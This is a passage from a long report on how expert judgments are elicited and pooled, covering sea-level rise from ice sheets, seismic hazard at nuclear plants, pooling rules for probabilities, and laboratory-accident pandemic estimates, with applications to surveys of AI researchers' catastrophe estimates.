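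The ranges had grown since 2012. On a comparable basis, the 2012 panel's 90% range was 74 cm wide for about 3.5 degrees of warming, while the 2018 range was 78 cm wide for only 2 degrees. Bamber and colleagues think this is because glaciologists had learned of more ways ice could be lost. One, proposed in 2016, is that tall ice cliffs could collapse under their own weight once the ice shelves in front of them are gone. More research can therefore make experts less certain, and a wide range doesn't by itself show that a field is immature.

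Bamber and colleagues tabulated only combined totals for 2100, not each expert's, so the 2012 panel remains the better guide to disagreement about the amount. But they did publish individual answers on whether the recent ice loss came from natural variability or from outside influences such as human-caused warming. Looking at the same satellite record, 18 of the 22 experts attributed Greenland's loss largely or entirely to outside influences. They disagreed more about West Antarctica, where seven leaned towards natural variability, seven leaned towards outside influences, and eight gave the two equal weight. Four experts attributed none of the loss there to outside influences, and four attributed all of it to them.

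Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues returned to the causes of the uncertainty in *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections* (2022). According to the paper, the main unknowns for this century are surface melting in Greenland and how well floating shelves hold back the Antarctic ice. The flow of ice in East Antarctica matters only in the next century, and only with strong warming.

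### What equal weights would have changed

The calibration scores of 20 experts in 2018 ranged from 0.52 down to about one in 70 million. The organisers had to leave out two others who had misread parts of the questionnaire. Eight experts, six from the American workshop and two from the European one, passed a cut-off of 0.01. Two of the eight together received 58% of the weight. The best-scoring cut-off would have kept only those two, but the organisers chose a lower one so that both workshops would be represented.

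Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise*, include a table of results with other expert weights for 5 degrees of warming in 2100. These results are about 8 cm lower than the main ones because they leave out the ice loss already under way in 2000–2010.

| Experts and weights | Links between processes | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
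|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, weighted by score | included | −1 cm | 43 cm | 170 cm |
| The same eight, weighted equally | included | −1 cm | 46 cm | 179 cm |
| Two best-scoring experts, weighted by score | left out | 1 cm | 51 cm | 130 cm |
| All 20 experts, weighted equally | left out | 12 cm | 81 cm | 177 cm |

The estimate depends much more on who is in the group of eight than on their exact weights, which hardly matter. Counting all 20 experts equally gives a median 30 cm, or almost 60%, higher than counting only the two best scorers. An earlier trial with nine experts and 3 degrees of warming was similar, with a median of 58 cm under equal weights and 31 cm when only the two best scorers counted. In both cases, the best scorers expected less sea-level rise than their colleagues, so a town that builds its sea wall to the weighted estimate is relying on the test to have picked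 out the right people.

Weighting can also change which side of a question a panel seems to favor. In 2010, Bamber and Aspinall's experts, weighted equally, gave a 60% chance that the recent loss of ice was part of a long-term trend. Weighting them by their performance on test questions lowered the figure to 34%. By 2012 the performance-weighted figure had risen to 50%, while the equal-weight figure had barely changed.

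### Whether the weights help

One argument for testing experts is that there is no other obvious way to find the good ones. Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict how well people judge uncertain facts. Most experts also do badly on the tests. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) collected the scores of 516 experts from 49 studies, and only 133 had a calibration score above 0.05.

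Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 earlier panels, most of them run by or with the Delft group, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes. In 27 panels, the performance-weighted combination scored better than both equal weights and the best single expert. In another 15, all the weight went to one expert, so the combination matched that expert's answers. Equal weights scored best in one panel, and the best single expert did in the remaining two.

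These results make the method look better than it is, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to test them. The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008 and argued for testing the weights on questions not used to set them. Abigail Colson and Cooke later did this with 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues extended the work to 49. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions in a study, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten seed questions has 45 such splits.

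Performance weights had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the weights made no difference, a result this lopsided would come up about once in five million tries. The typical advantage was a factor of 1.6, and it came entirely from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Whether the weights help therefore depends on how much one values a narrow range. Someone designing a sea wall may prefer a wide range that is more often right. Some evidence suggests that performance weights also improve best estimates. Compared with a simple average of the experts' medians, the median of the performance-weighted combination reduced prediction errors by 58%, and the median of the equally weighted combination by 29%.

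Another possibility is that some experts score well by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this by creating 1,000 shuffled panels for each of 49 studies. Each imaginary expert on these panels took the answer to each seed question from a randomly chosen member of the real panel. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better than others at this kind of question, although the test can't show that they are also better at questions about 2100.

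The weights given to individual experts are much less reliable. When Cooke and colleagues split the 16 seed questions from the 2018 ice study in every possible way, eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it, depending on which questions were used. Cooke and colleagues concede that their tests support the method in general but can't validate a specific set of weights.

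De Vries and van de Wal objected instead that the weights hide a lack of consensus that policymakers ought to see. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) replied that climate modellers also give more weight to models that reproduce past observations well. Bamber and his colleagues corrected a claim that the weights had relied on experts' self-ratings. They also showed that averaging experts' percentiles, which they took to be their critics' method, often produces badly calibrated results. These are good reasons to prefer the weighted estimate as a forecast, but they don't address the objection about hidden disagreement. Studies that also publish the individual answers would give policymakers both the forecast and a view of how far the experts disagree.

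Most of this evidence comes from people who developed the method or use it. Hanea and colleagues compared the method with two other well-known procedures for questioning experts, and they knew of no experiment large enough to show which works best.

### What the method would need for AI

Seed questions about near-term AI progress are easy to write, because anyone can look up the answers, such as test scores or company revenues, within a year or so. The calibration formula would also work with the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives, with a quarter of the true values expected in each of the four intervals.

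But the formula treats each question as an independent test, and one surprise tends to affect many AI questions at once. Suppose an expert expects slow progress, and progress that year turns out to be fast. Of the ten AI test scores she predicted, one falls just below her median, four fall between her median and her 95th percentile, and five fall above that. Her calibration score is 0.0003, and she gets no weight. If the ten results amount to about two independent pieces of evidence, N should be 2 instead of 10, and her score would be 0.28. Seed questions would therefore have to cover different subjects, such as regulation, accidents and public use, as well as model performance.

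Catastrophe questions are harder still, because percentiles have no clear meaning for a one-off event. The classical model has a version for probabilities, in which experts sort events into groups such as 10% or 20% likely. This version needs many events in every group, and the experts in the 2023 survey disagreed mostly about small probabilities. If ten events each have a 1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none happens, and this rises to 99% if each has a 0.1% chance. Ten seed events would therefore almost never show whether an expert who said 1% or one who said 0.1% was right.

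Skill on seed questions may not carry over to the real ones. Cooke and Goossens cite research showing that people's results on general-knowledge questions don't predict their results in their own field, so seed questions have to closely resemble the questions of interest. One of their panels used very similar questions. Property managers forecast office rents in Dutch cities as seed questions, then the rents of their firm's own buildings, and the organisers could check both within a year. The ice studies extrapolate much further, from recent measurements to 2100 and beyond, but the same melting, snowfall and ice flow are at work throughout. An AI catastrophe would depend on things that next year's AI test scores barely measure, such as whether very capable systems can be controlled and what governments would do about them. Predicting those scores correctly therefore wouldn't show that a researcher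 knows anything special about control or government action.

The 49 studies include panels on political violence and geopolitics, so the method shouldn't be ruled out for AI just because people's behaviour is involved. None of the studies is about AI, though, and *SEJ applications* (2022), a long list of work with the method, has headings for nuclear safety, public health, aviation, information security and finance but none for AI. The AI surveys and panels described in earlier sections report medians or averages that weight every expert equally.

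Weights would also matter far more for AI than they do for ice. The five experts mentioned earlier put the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, for a simple average of 13%. If one of them received all the weight, as happened in a third of the Delft panels, the combined answer could be as low as 0.1% or as high as 50%, and swapping a few seed questions might move it from one extreme to the other. When suitable seed questions can't be found, Cooke and Goossens advise a more modest goal, such as a census of the field's opinions. That is the better choice for now when estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

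### The spread in numbers

The first two rows come from de Vries and van de Wal's reconstruction of the 2012 answers. The third is calculated from the 22 individual answers that Bamber and colleagues published. As before, the last column is estimated from the quartile ratio.

| Question and respondents | Median | Middle half | Quartile ratio | Standard deviation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
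| Sea-level rise from ice sheets, 2010–2100, experts' 50th percentiles; 13 experts, 2012 | 35 cm | 25 to 51 cm | 2.0 | about 0.2 |
| The same, experts' 95th percentiles | 53 cm | 38 to 77 cm | 2.0 | about 0.2 |
| Share of West Antarctica's recent change due to outside influences; 22 experts, 2018 | 50% | 30% to 70% | 2.3 | about 0.3 |

The estimate of 0.3 in the last row is too low, because it takes no account of the four experts who answered 0%.

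## Earthquake hazard at nuclear plants and the effect of how answers are combined

Seismic hazard is how often per year the shaking at a site exceeds a given level. Ordinary building codes typically use the shaking that a site exceeds about once in 475 years (Renault, 2014, *Approach and challenges for the seismic hazard assessment of nuclear power plants*). Safety analyses for Swiss nuclear plants must cover shaking that a site would exceed only once in ten million years. No written record goes back nearly that far, so the estimates rely heavily on expert judgment. The ice studies used test questions to decide how much weight to give each expert. Earthquake specialists ran into a more basic problem in the 1980s, when they found that a panel's result could depend mostly on which kind of average the analyst used.

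### From earthquakes to a yearly frequency

To estimate the hazard, an analyst needs to know where earthquakes can start and how often, how the shaking weakens with distance, and how the ground under the plant changes it. The basic calculation adds up the contributions of all the places where earthquakes can start:

yearly frequency = Σ (earthquakes per year from a source) × (chance that one of them exceeds the level at the site)

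Suppose a region has one large earthquake every 200 years, and one in ten of them strikes close to the plant. If a close earthquake has a 30% chance of exceeding the chosen level of shaking, and a distant one has a 1% chance, the frequency is

1/200 × (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%) = 0.000195 per year

or 195 times in a million years. Another expert may think the local rock carries shaking better, and put the two chances at 60% and 5%. If she also expects large earthquakes twice as often, she gets 1,050 times in a million years. Neither disagreement is extreme, but together they multiply the result by more than five.

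Analysts repeat the calculation for many levels of shaking to draw a hazard curve. Each curve already allows for chance, since two similar earthquakes can shake the same spot differently. To show what experts don't know, analysts draw a separate curve for each plausible set of assumptions and give each curve a weight. They can report the mean, the median or any other percentile of the curves.

### Two studies of the same reactors

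In 1886, a large earthquake struck Charleston, South Carolina. About a century later, the US Geological Survey advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a similar earthquake might happen elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Two large studies of reactor sites east of the Rocky Mountains followed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran one with the Commission's funding, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research organisation, produced the other.

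Hanks (1997), in *Imperfect science*, reports that the median estimates generally agreed, while the means at several sites differed by a factor of 100 or more. The medians agreed only roughly, since a National Research Council panel that compared three widely separated sites found Livermore's median well above EPRI's at two of them. The studies did rank the sites by hazard in about the same order.

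The means differed so much because Livermore's estimates were more spread out. When estimates span several orders of magnitude, the largest ones dominate an arithmetic mean. If the logarithms of the estimates follow a bell curve, the effect is easy to calculate:

mean = median × 10^(1.15 × s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms. With s at 0.5, the mean is about twice the median. With s at 1 it is 14 times the median, and with s at 1.5 it is about 390 times. Two studies could therefore have the same median and still report means that differ by a factor of 200, just because one was less certain.

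Livermore first traced the gap to three differences in method. The two studies had used different cutoffs for excluding small earthquakes and different models of shaking, and only Livermore had corrected for local ground conditions. The National Research Council panel pointed out that this didn't explain why competent scientists with much the same knowledge had made such different choices. Further work at Livermore found that the underlying cause was how the organisers had elicited the experts' judgments. Once the researchers took this into account, the gap between the mean hazard curves shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

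Most of a hundredfold gap disappeared without a breakthrough in seismology, so a wide gap between two published estimates in a field doesn't show that the underlying science is equally unsettled.

### How one answer can dominate the mean

Suppose five experts estimate how often shaking at a site will exceed a dangerous level, and their answers are 1, 10, 10, 100 and 10,000 times in a million years. The table shows the results of combining these answers under different rules, and how those results would change if the highest answer were 1,000.

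| Rule | Times in a million years | Once in | If the highest answer were 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 100,000 years | 10 |
| Geometric mean | about 40 | 25,000 years | 25 |
| Arithmetic mean | about 2,024 | 494 years | 224 |
| Arithmetic mean, with a weight of 1 in 100 for the highest answer | about 130 | 7,700 years | 40 |

The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, which is the same as averaging their logarithms and converting back. A factor of ten upwards and a factor of ten downwards therefore cancel out.

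The highest of the five experts' answers accounts for 99% of the arithmetic mean, so a regulator who uses the mean is relying almost entirely on one expert's opinion. If the other four experts all multiplied their estimates by ten, the mean would rise by only 11%.

The arithmetic mean is still defensible. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the expected number of dangerous shakes in a million years is 2,024, because there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 10,000. Anyone who prefers the median for deciding how strong to build the plant is in effect claiming that the fifth expert is much less likely to be right than the others. That claim may be true, but they need to give reasons for it.

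### Experts as evaluators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and EPRI appointed a seven-member committee to reconcile the two studies. After Livermore found the cause of the gap, the sponsors asked the committee for general guidelines instead. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), attributes differences between hazard studies to procedure rather than technical matters.

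*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), a shorter account by the same committee, lists what had gone wrong in earlier studies. The experts had met face to face too little. Some had to defend their own theories while judging everybody else's. Sponsors had fixed in advance the formula for combining answers, and nobody was clearly responsible for the result.

The committee wanted experts to act as evaluators, who weigh the whole range of published models and data, including work they disagree with. Advocates of a particular model can defend it to the panel, which then judges it on its merits. A team of usually two or three people runs the discussions and takes responsibility for the combined result. The team can ask listeners to explain an argument back to the person who made it, whether or not they accept it. Each expert first gives their own view with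 its uncertainty, then estimates the range of views among all informed scientists.

The committee distinguished four kinds of consensus:

- All the experts believe the same model, or the same value for some quantity.
- All the experts give the same probability distribution.
- The experts agree that a combined distribution represents the panel.
- The experts agree that a combined distribution represents the wider scientific community.

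The committee wanted experts to agree on what views the wider expert community held, which it considered potentially the easiest kind of agreement to reach. For example, two seismologists who disagree about whether a fault is active may readily agree that about a third of their colleagues think it is.

Budnitz and colleagues hoped that such discussions would usually justify giving all the experts equal weight. They thought equal weights make sense if the experts are equally informed and credible, and are either independent or all dependent on each other to about the same degree. Because scientists with similar training and data are hardly independent, the committee tried to make their dependence more equal by having them all study the same data and work through each other's reasoning.

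Under this method, an evaluator who covers the whole community's range of opinion includes other people's disagreements in their own uncertainty. A study will therefore show experts giving more similar answers with wider individual ranges, even if nobody has changed their mind about the earthquakes.

### The expert who was certain

One expert in an earlier study gave a 100% probability to future earthquakes of intensity XII throughout the northeastern United States. Intensity XII, the highest level on the Modified Mercalli scale of earthquake effects, means total destruction. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this opinion a fifth of the total weight. The organisers could reduce that weight, but they would then be replacing the panel's judgment with their own.

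The committee's solution was to treat the panel as a sample of the scientific community. The organisers ask everyone on the panel, including the outlier, how many other specialists share the outlier's view. If the panel agrees that the outlier is the only one in a hundred who holds it, the organisers can give that view a weight of one in a hundred. In the example of the five frequencies, this lowers the mean from 2,024 to 130, though the highest answer still contributes 77% of the new mean.

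Budnitz and colleagues treat an expert as an outlier only if the expert's interpretation is far from everyone else's and the expert cannot support it with data or reasoning that the others find solid. This rule protects a lone expert with good evidence, as long as the others recognise that the evidence is good. But it settles a scientific question partly by counting supporters, which is the weakness Ha-Duong saw in the climate interviews. It gives a fair picture of what a profession believes, which is what a regulator needs if it has already decided to trust the profession.

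For AI, people would first have to agree on who belongs to the profession. An extinction estimate of 25% is ordinary among the safety leaders surveyed in 2026. About a quarter of AI researchers gave 20% or more, so it isn't an outlier among them either.

### Four rules for probabilities

A frequency can be any positive number, but a probability can't exceed 100%, and this changes how the rules behave. The linear pool, the weighted average used in the ice studies, becomes the ordinary mean when all the weights are equal. The geometric mean of odds works on the odds instead:

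pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

where o₁ to oₙ are the experts' odds. Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds turns them back into a probability. Forecasters sometimes go further and raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, which pushes the probability away from 50% and towards 0 or 1. They call this extremising.

The table applies the rules to the five probabilities from the start of the report, and then changes the lowest or the highest answer.

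| Rule | Answers 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 50% | Lowest becomes one in a million | Highest becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 13.2% | 13.2% | 23.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 0.9% | 8.2% |
| The same, extremised with a power of 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.09% | 2.6% |

The linear pool is the right rule for someone who thinks that one of the experts has the correct probability but can't tell which. Its pooled probabilities for a complete set of outcomes also always add up to 100%. But the size of very small answers barely affects the result. If an expert lowers their answer from one in a thousand to one in a million, a thousandfold change, the pooled figure stays at 13.2%.

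**The median** ignores extreme answers in both directions and gives almost the same result with probabilities, odds or logarithms. It is unstable when a panel has split into two camps. If two experts say 1% and three say 99%, the median is 99%. If one of the three switches to 1%, the median drops to 1%, while the linear pool only moves from 60% to 40%.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities, and it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the experts' answers are combined. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities, can give different results. Suppose one expert gives an event 1% and another gives it 50%, and both then see evidence that multiplies their odds by ten. Their probabilities rise to 9% and 91%, which average 50%. If the analyst averages the original probabilities first, getting 25.5%, and then applies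 the evidence, the result is 77%. An analyst using the linear pool can remove this inconsistency by giving more weight to the expert who found the new evidence less surprising.

The geometric mean of odds also has two drawbacks. A single answer of 0% makes the combined result 0%, however many people disagree. The combined probabilities for several outcomes also may not add up to 100%. If one expert gives three outcomes 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%, the combined figures are 40%, 40% and 10%, a total of 90%.

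**Extremising** makes sense when experts have different pieces of evidence. Suppose an event has a 50% chance at first, and two people independently find clues that would each raise it to 70%. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and get 84%. Averaging the two answers gives only 70%, because it treats the second clue as a repetition of the first.

### What resolved forecasts show

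Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested such rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Their extremising formula, which works on the log odds, did better than several widely used alternatives. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, found that the geometric mean of odds beat the plain average on resolved questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus, and that extremising improved it further.

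Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme*, explain why this works. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and so is sensibly cautious. Random errors also pull answers towards the middle, because a person whose considered view is 98% has much more room to err downwards than upwards.

These are good reasons to extremise a crowd's forecast of next year's elections, but much weaker reasons to extremise its forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened. The usual scores differ very little between small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a squared error of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 0.000001. An extremising rule can therefore get the best score in a test on ordinary questions even if it regularly turns 1% into 0.1% for no good reason.

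### The same survey at 16%, 5% or 1%

The 1,321 answers that AI researchers gave to the main extinction question in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both numbers are correct summaries. The median describes a researcher in the middle of the field, while someone who considers every researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean as their own probability.

The survey's mean is about three times its median, compared with about 200 times in the earthquake example. With 1,321 respondents, one answer of 100% adds less than 0.08 percentage points to the mean, so no single person can distort it as the fifth earthquake expert does. The mean is high because a large minority gave high answers, so the committee's treatment of outliers would hardly change it.

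Calculating the geometric mean of odds requires the individual answers. But if the quartiles are 1% and 20%, as the published width suggests, the answers are roughly symmetric around 5% in log odds, and the geometric mean should also be about 5%. Answers of exactly 0% make this estimate uncertain, because it depends on what replaces them. If one respondent in ten had answered 0%, replacing those zeros with one in a million would give pooled odds twice as high as replacing them with one in a billion.

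Extremising the researchers' 5% with a power of 1.5 lowers it to 1.2%, and a power of 2 lowers it to 0.3%. This pushes the forecast away from 50%, which assumes that someone without any evidence would start at 50%. An advocate could use the lower figures to argue that the researchers "really" consider extinction very unlikely, but that argument depends on the same assumption. If someone without evidence would instead start at 1%, because catastrophes of this size are rare, then the researchers' 5% means that the evidence has raised the probability. Applying the same power of 1.5 to the change in the odds then raises the pooled figure to 10.7%.

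There is also little reason to think that each researcher has separate evidence, since they read many of the same papers and follow the same product releases. Unless we know more about what each person's estimate is based on, extremising the survey result in either direction adds a guess to the data. Reporting both the median and the mean is more informative, because the gap between them shows that the answers are lopsided.

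### Averaging dates

The AI surveys pool dates in a similar way. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers, giving the probability that a milestone will be reached by each year, and then averaged the curves. This is a linear pool of the researchers' probabilities for each year.

Adamczewski's reanalysis used the median of the curves. He was unsure which rule was best and considered the average reasonable, but the median has the practical advantage of giving the same result whether one compares the researchers' probabilities for a given year or their years for a given probability. With the questions about tasks and occupations combined, the median researcher gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also replaced the original curves with ones that pass exactly through each person's answers, which made only a small difference.

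The choice between the mean and the median matters most where the answers are lopsided. The median chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years was 2%, but 15% of the researchers gave at least 30%. These figures imply a mean of at least 5%, more than double the median. For tasks, where the median was 30%, the published percentiles imply a mean between 23% and 52%, so the mean and median may not differ much.

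Averaging predicted years can be seriously misleading. Suppose one researcher is sure that a milestone will come in 5 to 15 years, and another is sure that it will take 80 to 120. If their best guesses are 10 and 100 years, the average is 55, which both consider impossible. Averaging their probabilities correctly represents the split, giving a 50% chance that the milestone comes within 15 years and no further increase in that chance until year 80. If anyone answers "never", the average year can't be calculated.

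### PEGASOS

Switzerland gave the committee's method one of its largest trials. In 1999 the Swiss nuclear regulator told the operators of the country's four nuclear plants to produce new hazard studies using the method's most elaborate version. The project, PEGASOS, finished in 2004. According to Renault, who works for the Swiss nuclear industry association swissnuclear, the organisers held 13 workshops and 17 elicitation meetings. Four teams of three experts studied where earthquakes start, five experts estimated how strongly rock would shake, and four others assessed the ground under the plants.

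In *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, Abrahamson, Coppersmith and colleagues (2004) report that uncertainty remained, with the 85th percentile of the hazard on rock 20 times the 15th at a mean frequency of once in 10,000 years. The ratio was 30 in a similar study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada.

Small Swiss earthquakes shake the ground less than models from elsewhere predict. Much of the Swiss uncertainty came from not knowing whether large ones would too. The experts had to judge this because Switzerland had too few recordings of strong earthquakes to settle it.

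Abrahamson and colleagues found that the uncertainty each expert expressed contributed more to the total than differences between the experts did. They took this as a sign that the experts had seriously considered the views of the wider community. They may well be right, but the method is also designed to produce this result. The result doesn't show that Swiss and foreign seismologists agreed before the workshops began. Any comparison with a survey of AI researchers should also take into account that they weren't asked to represent their colleagues' opinions.

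### The dispute about the Swiss results

Klügel (2005), a risk analyst at the Gösgen plant, criticized the project in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*. He argued that the method can greatly overestimate the hazard in places with few earthquakes, because it doesn't limit how much uncertainty the experts can add. The preliminary results had failed all his benchmark tests. Wang (2005), a geologist in Kentucky, quoted with approval Klügel's finding that the available Swiss records couldn't explain the results.

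Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, replied that what Klügel called tests were just other hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, and that their different answers had no particular significance. They also complained that he had published his attack before the project's report was public, so readers couldn't check his claims.

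Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Klügel's employer might have had to pay for stronger buildings, while three of the people who signed the reply had also written the project's report. Klügel had a point about the arithmetic. Wider uncertainty raises the mean even if the median stays the same, as the formula relating the two shows, so a process that encourages experts to widen their ranges can raise the official hazard without any new evidence of danger. Renault later wrote that a better common understanding of data and models among the teams could have avoided some unnecessary uncertainty, and the follow-up project held workshops to keep experts from counting the same uncertainty twice.

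But any inflation may not have been large. Abrahamson and colleagues attribute most of the difference from earlier Swiss studies to a mistake in those studies, which hadn't properly allowed for the random variation in shaking. After correcting for this, they found the old results comparable to the new ones.

Historical records can't easily settle the argument either. If shaking of a certain strength happens once in 10,000 years on average, there is a 95% chance that 500 years of history contain no example. If it happens once in 1,000 years, the chance is still 61%, so 500 years without such shaking is only weak evidence against the higher estimate.

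The follow-up project, which ran from 2008 to 2013, was meant to reduce the uncertainty with new data, but some of the measurements at first increased it. Renault reports that different techniques for probing the soil under the plants produced significantly different models, and that contractors using different software got notably different results from identical inputs. Even so, the experts' refined models of the ground reduced the overall uncertainty about site effects.

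The regulator, ENSI, didn't accept the final results. Its review (ENSI 2015) approved the new work on shaking and local ground conditions but found the work on earthquake sources deficient. The organisers had mostly reused the source models from 2004, updated with a new earthquake catalogue. These changes had a significant effect on the hazard, but this became clear only late in the project, when, as ENSI explains, the experts no longer had a chance to question or confirm their assessments. swissnuclear (2015) disputed the regulator's criticisms point by point. As with the American studies, much of the problem came from how the organisers had used the experts.

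Newer evidence suggests that the committee's method makes the uncertainty reported by studies more consistent but doesn't reduce it much. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, compared 30 studies of individual sites, about half of which had followed the committee's guidelines. The level of effort had little effect on how much uncertainty a study reported, but reported uncertainty varied more among studies that hadn't used the guidelines. It was generally larger in geologically stable regions, where experts have fewer strong earthquakes to learn from.

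### A factor of 20 or a factor of 2

The Swiss results can also be expressed as the strength of shaking that occurs with a fixed frequency, instead of how often shaking exceeds a fixed level. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas cite an analysis of PEGASOS and the follow-up project at the Beznau plant, in which the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the shaking was between 0.35 and 0.57. The 84th percentile was therefore about two to three times the 16th.

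The frequency of shaking falls steeply as its strength increases, so experts who are uncertain by a factor of two or three about the strength can be uncertain by a factor of 20 about the frequency, as with the upper tail of climate sensitivity. The comparison is approximate because the two figures refer to somewhat different frequencies, but Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found that the uncertainty about strength hardly changes from one frequency to another.

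### The spread in numbers

Most hazard studies publish only the combined uncertainty of their models, which mixes disagreement between experts with each expert's own uncertainty. The quartile ratios below are estimates from the published ranges, as before. The row for differences between the PEGASOS experts gives an upper limit, because those differences were found to make up less than half of the total variance.

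| Quantity and study | Published spread | Quartile ratio | Standard deviation of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly frequency of damaging shaking, eastern US sites; Livermore and EPRI, 1980s | a factor of 5 or more from the 15th to the 85th percentile | at least about 3 | at least about 0.3 |
| Yearly frequency of strong shaking on rock; PEGASOS, 2004 | a factor of 20 from the 15th to the 85th percentile | about 7 | about 0.6 |
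| The same, differences between experts only | not published | below about 4 | below about 0.45 |
| Yearly frequency of strong shaking; Yucca Mountain | a factor of 30 from the 15th to the 85th percentile | about 9 | about 0.7 |
| Strength of shaking at a fixed frequency, Beznau; PEGASOS and its follow-up | a factor of about 2 to 3 from the 16th to the 84th percentile | about 1.6 to 2.2 | about 0.15 to 0.25 |

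## Biological attacks, laboratory accidents and epidemics

Biosecurity experts have less evidence than earthquake specialists. Large biological attacks are rare, and nobody has proved that a laboratory accident ever started a pandemic. The experts also can't always argue openly. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament collected no written reasons for forecasts of extinction from pathogens, because the reasons might have contained dangerous information.

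### A survey about attacks

In 2015, Crystal Boddie and three colleagues published a survey in *Science* of 59 US experts on how likely a large-scale biological weapons attack was within ten years. The panel included biologists, public health specialists and people who worked on counterterrorism. Like the later study of AI risks, the survey used the Delphi method, with two anonymous rounds. The second round may have changed some answers, but the panel still didn't agree. In *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a talk at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, Boddie (2015) summed up the result as "large disagreement among US experts about the threat".

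The experts also disagreed about whether intelligence services would give usable warning of an attack. In Boddie's chart, their estimates range from 5% to 75%, with no more than 11 responses at any one value. They agreed more on comparisons, rating an attack by a state as significantly less likely than one by terrorists or other groups. When asked whether there was a "red line" for research on biological threats, 51 of the 59 said yes, but few defined it.

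An expert's base rate for biological attacks depends on which record they use. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, about one every 18 months. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* counts 18 known or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000, which implies roughly a 20% chance per year. But most of those came before the treaty banning biological weapons, from countries that have since closed their programmes. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds few recorded cases of deliberate use since the treaty.

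Judging by the terrorism record, another attack of some kind within ten years is almost certain, so an expert's estimate depends on how many of the 33 recorded attacks she considers large enough to count. The chance of another such attack within ten years is about 18% if she counts one and about 45% if she counts three.

### Two calculations a factor of two billion apart

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the danger of an accident. Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose laboratory studied how influenza spreads between ferrets, replied six weeks later. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between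 Ferrets*, used the same basic formula:

chance of a pandemic = chance that a worker catches the virus × chance that the infection spreads widely

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of a laboratory infection from two accident records. American laboratories that handle the most tightly regulated pathogens had reported four infections in high-security facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. A US government research institute had recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby took the chance that an infection would cause a pandemic, 5% to 60%, from simple models of how epidemics start. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per worker-year.

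Fouchier also started from the American reports, but pointed out that none of the infections involved a virus. He therefore assumed fewer than one infection in 70,000 worker-years, then lowered that rate to account for each precaution in his own laboratory. He concluded that an accident there would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. The table shows how each step adds to the gap between the two estimates per worker-year.

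| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per worker-year | 1 in 100 | under 1 in 70,000 | 700 |
| Sealed equipment, training and working in pairs | no reduction | at least 10 times safer | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | no reduction | 65% fewer infections | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | no reduction | 80% fewer infections | 5 |
| Infected staff give off less virus | no reduction | 100 times less spread | 100 |
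| Quarantine | no reduction | 100 times less spread | 100 |
| Virus spreads less well than pandemic influenza | no reduction | half as much spread | 2 |
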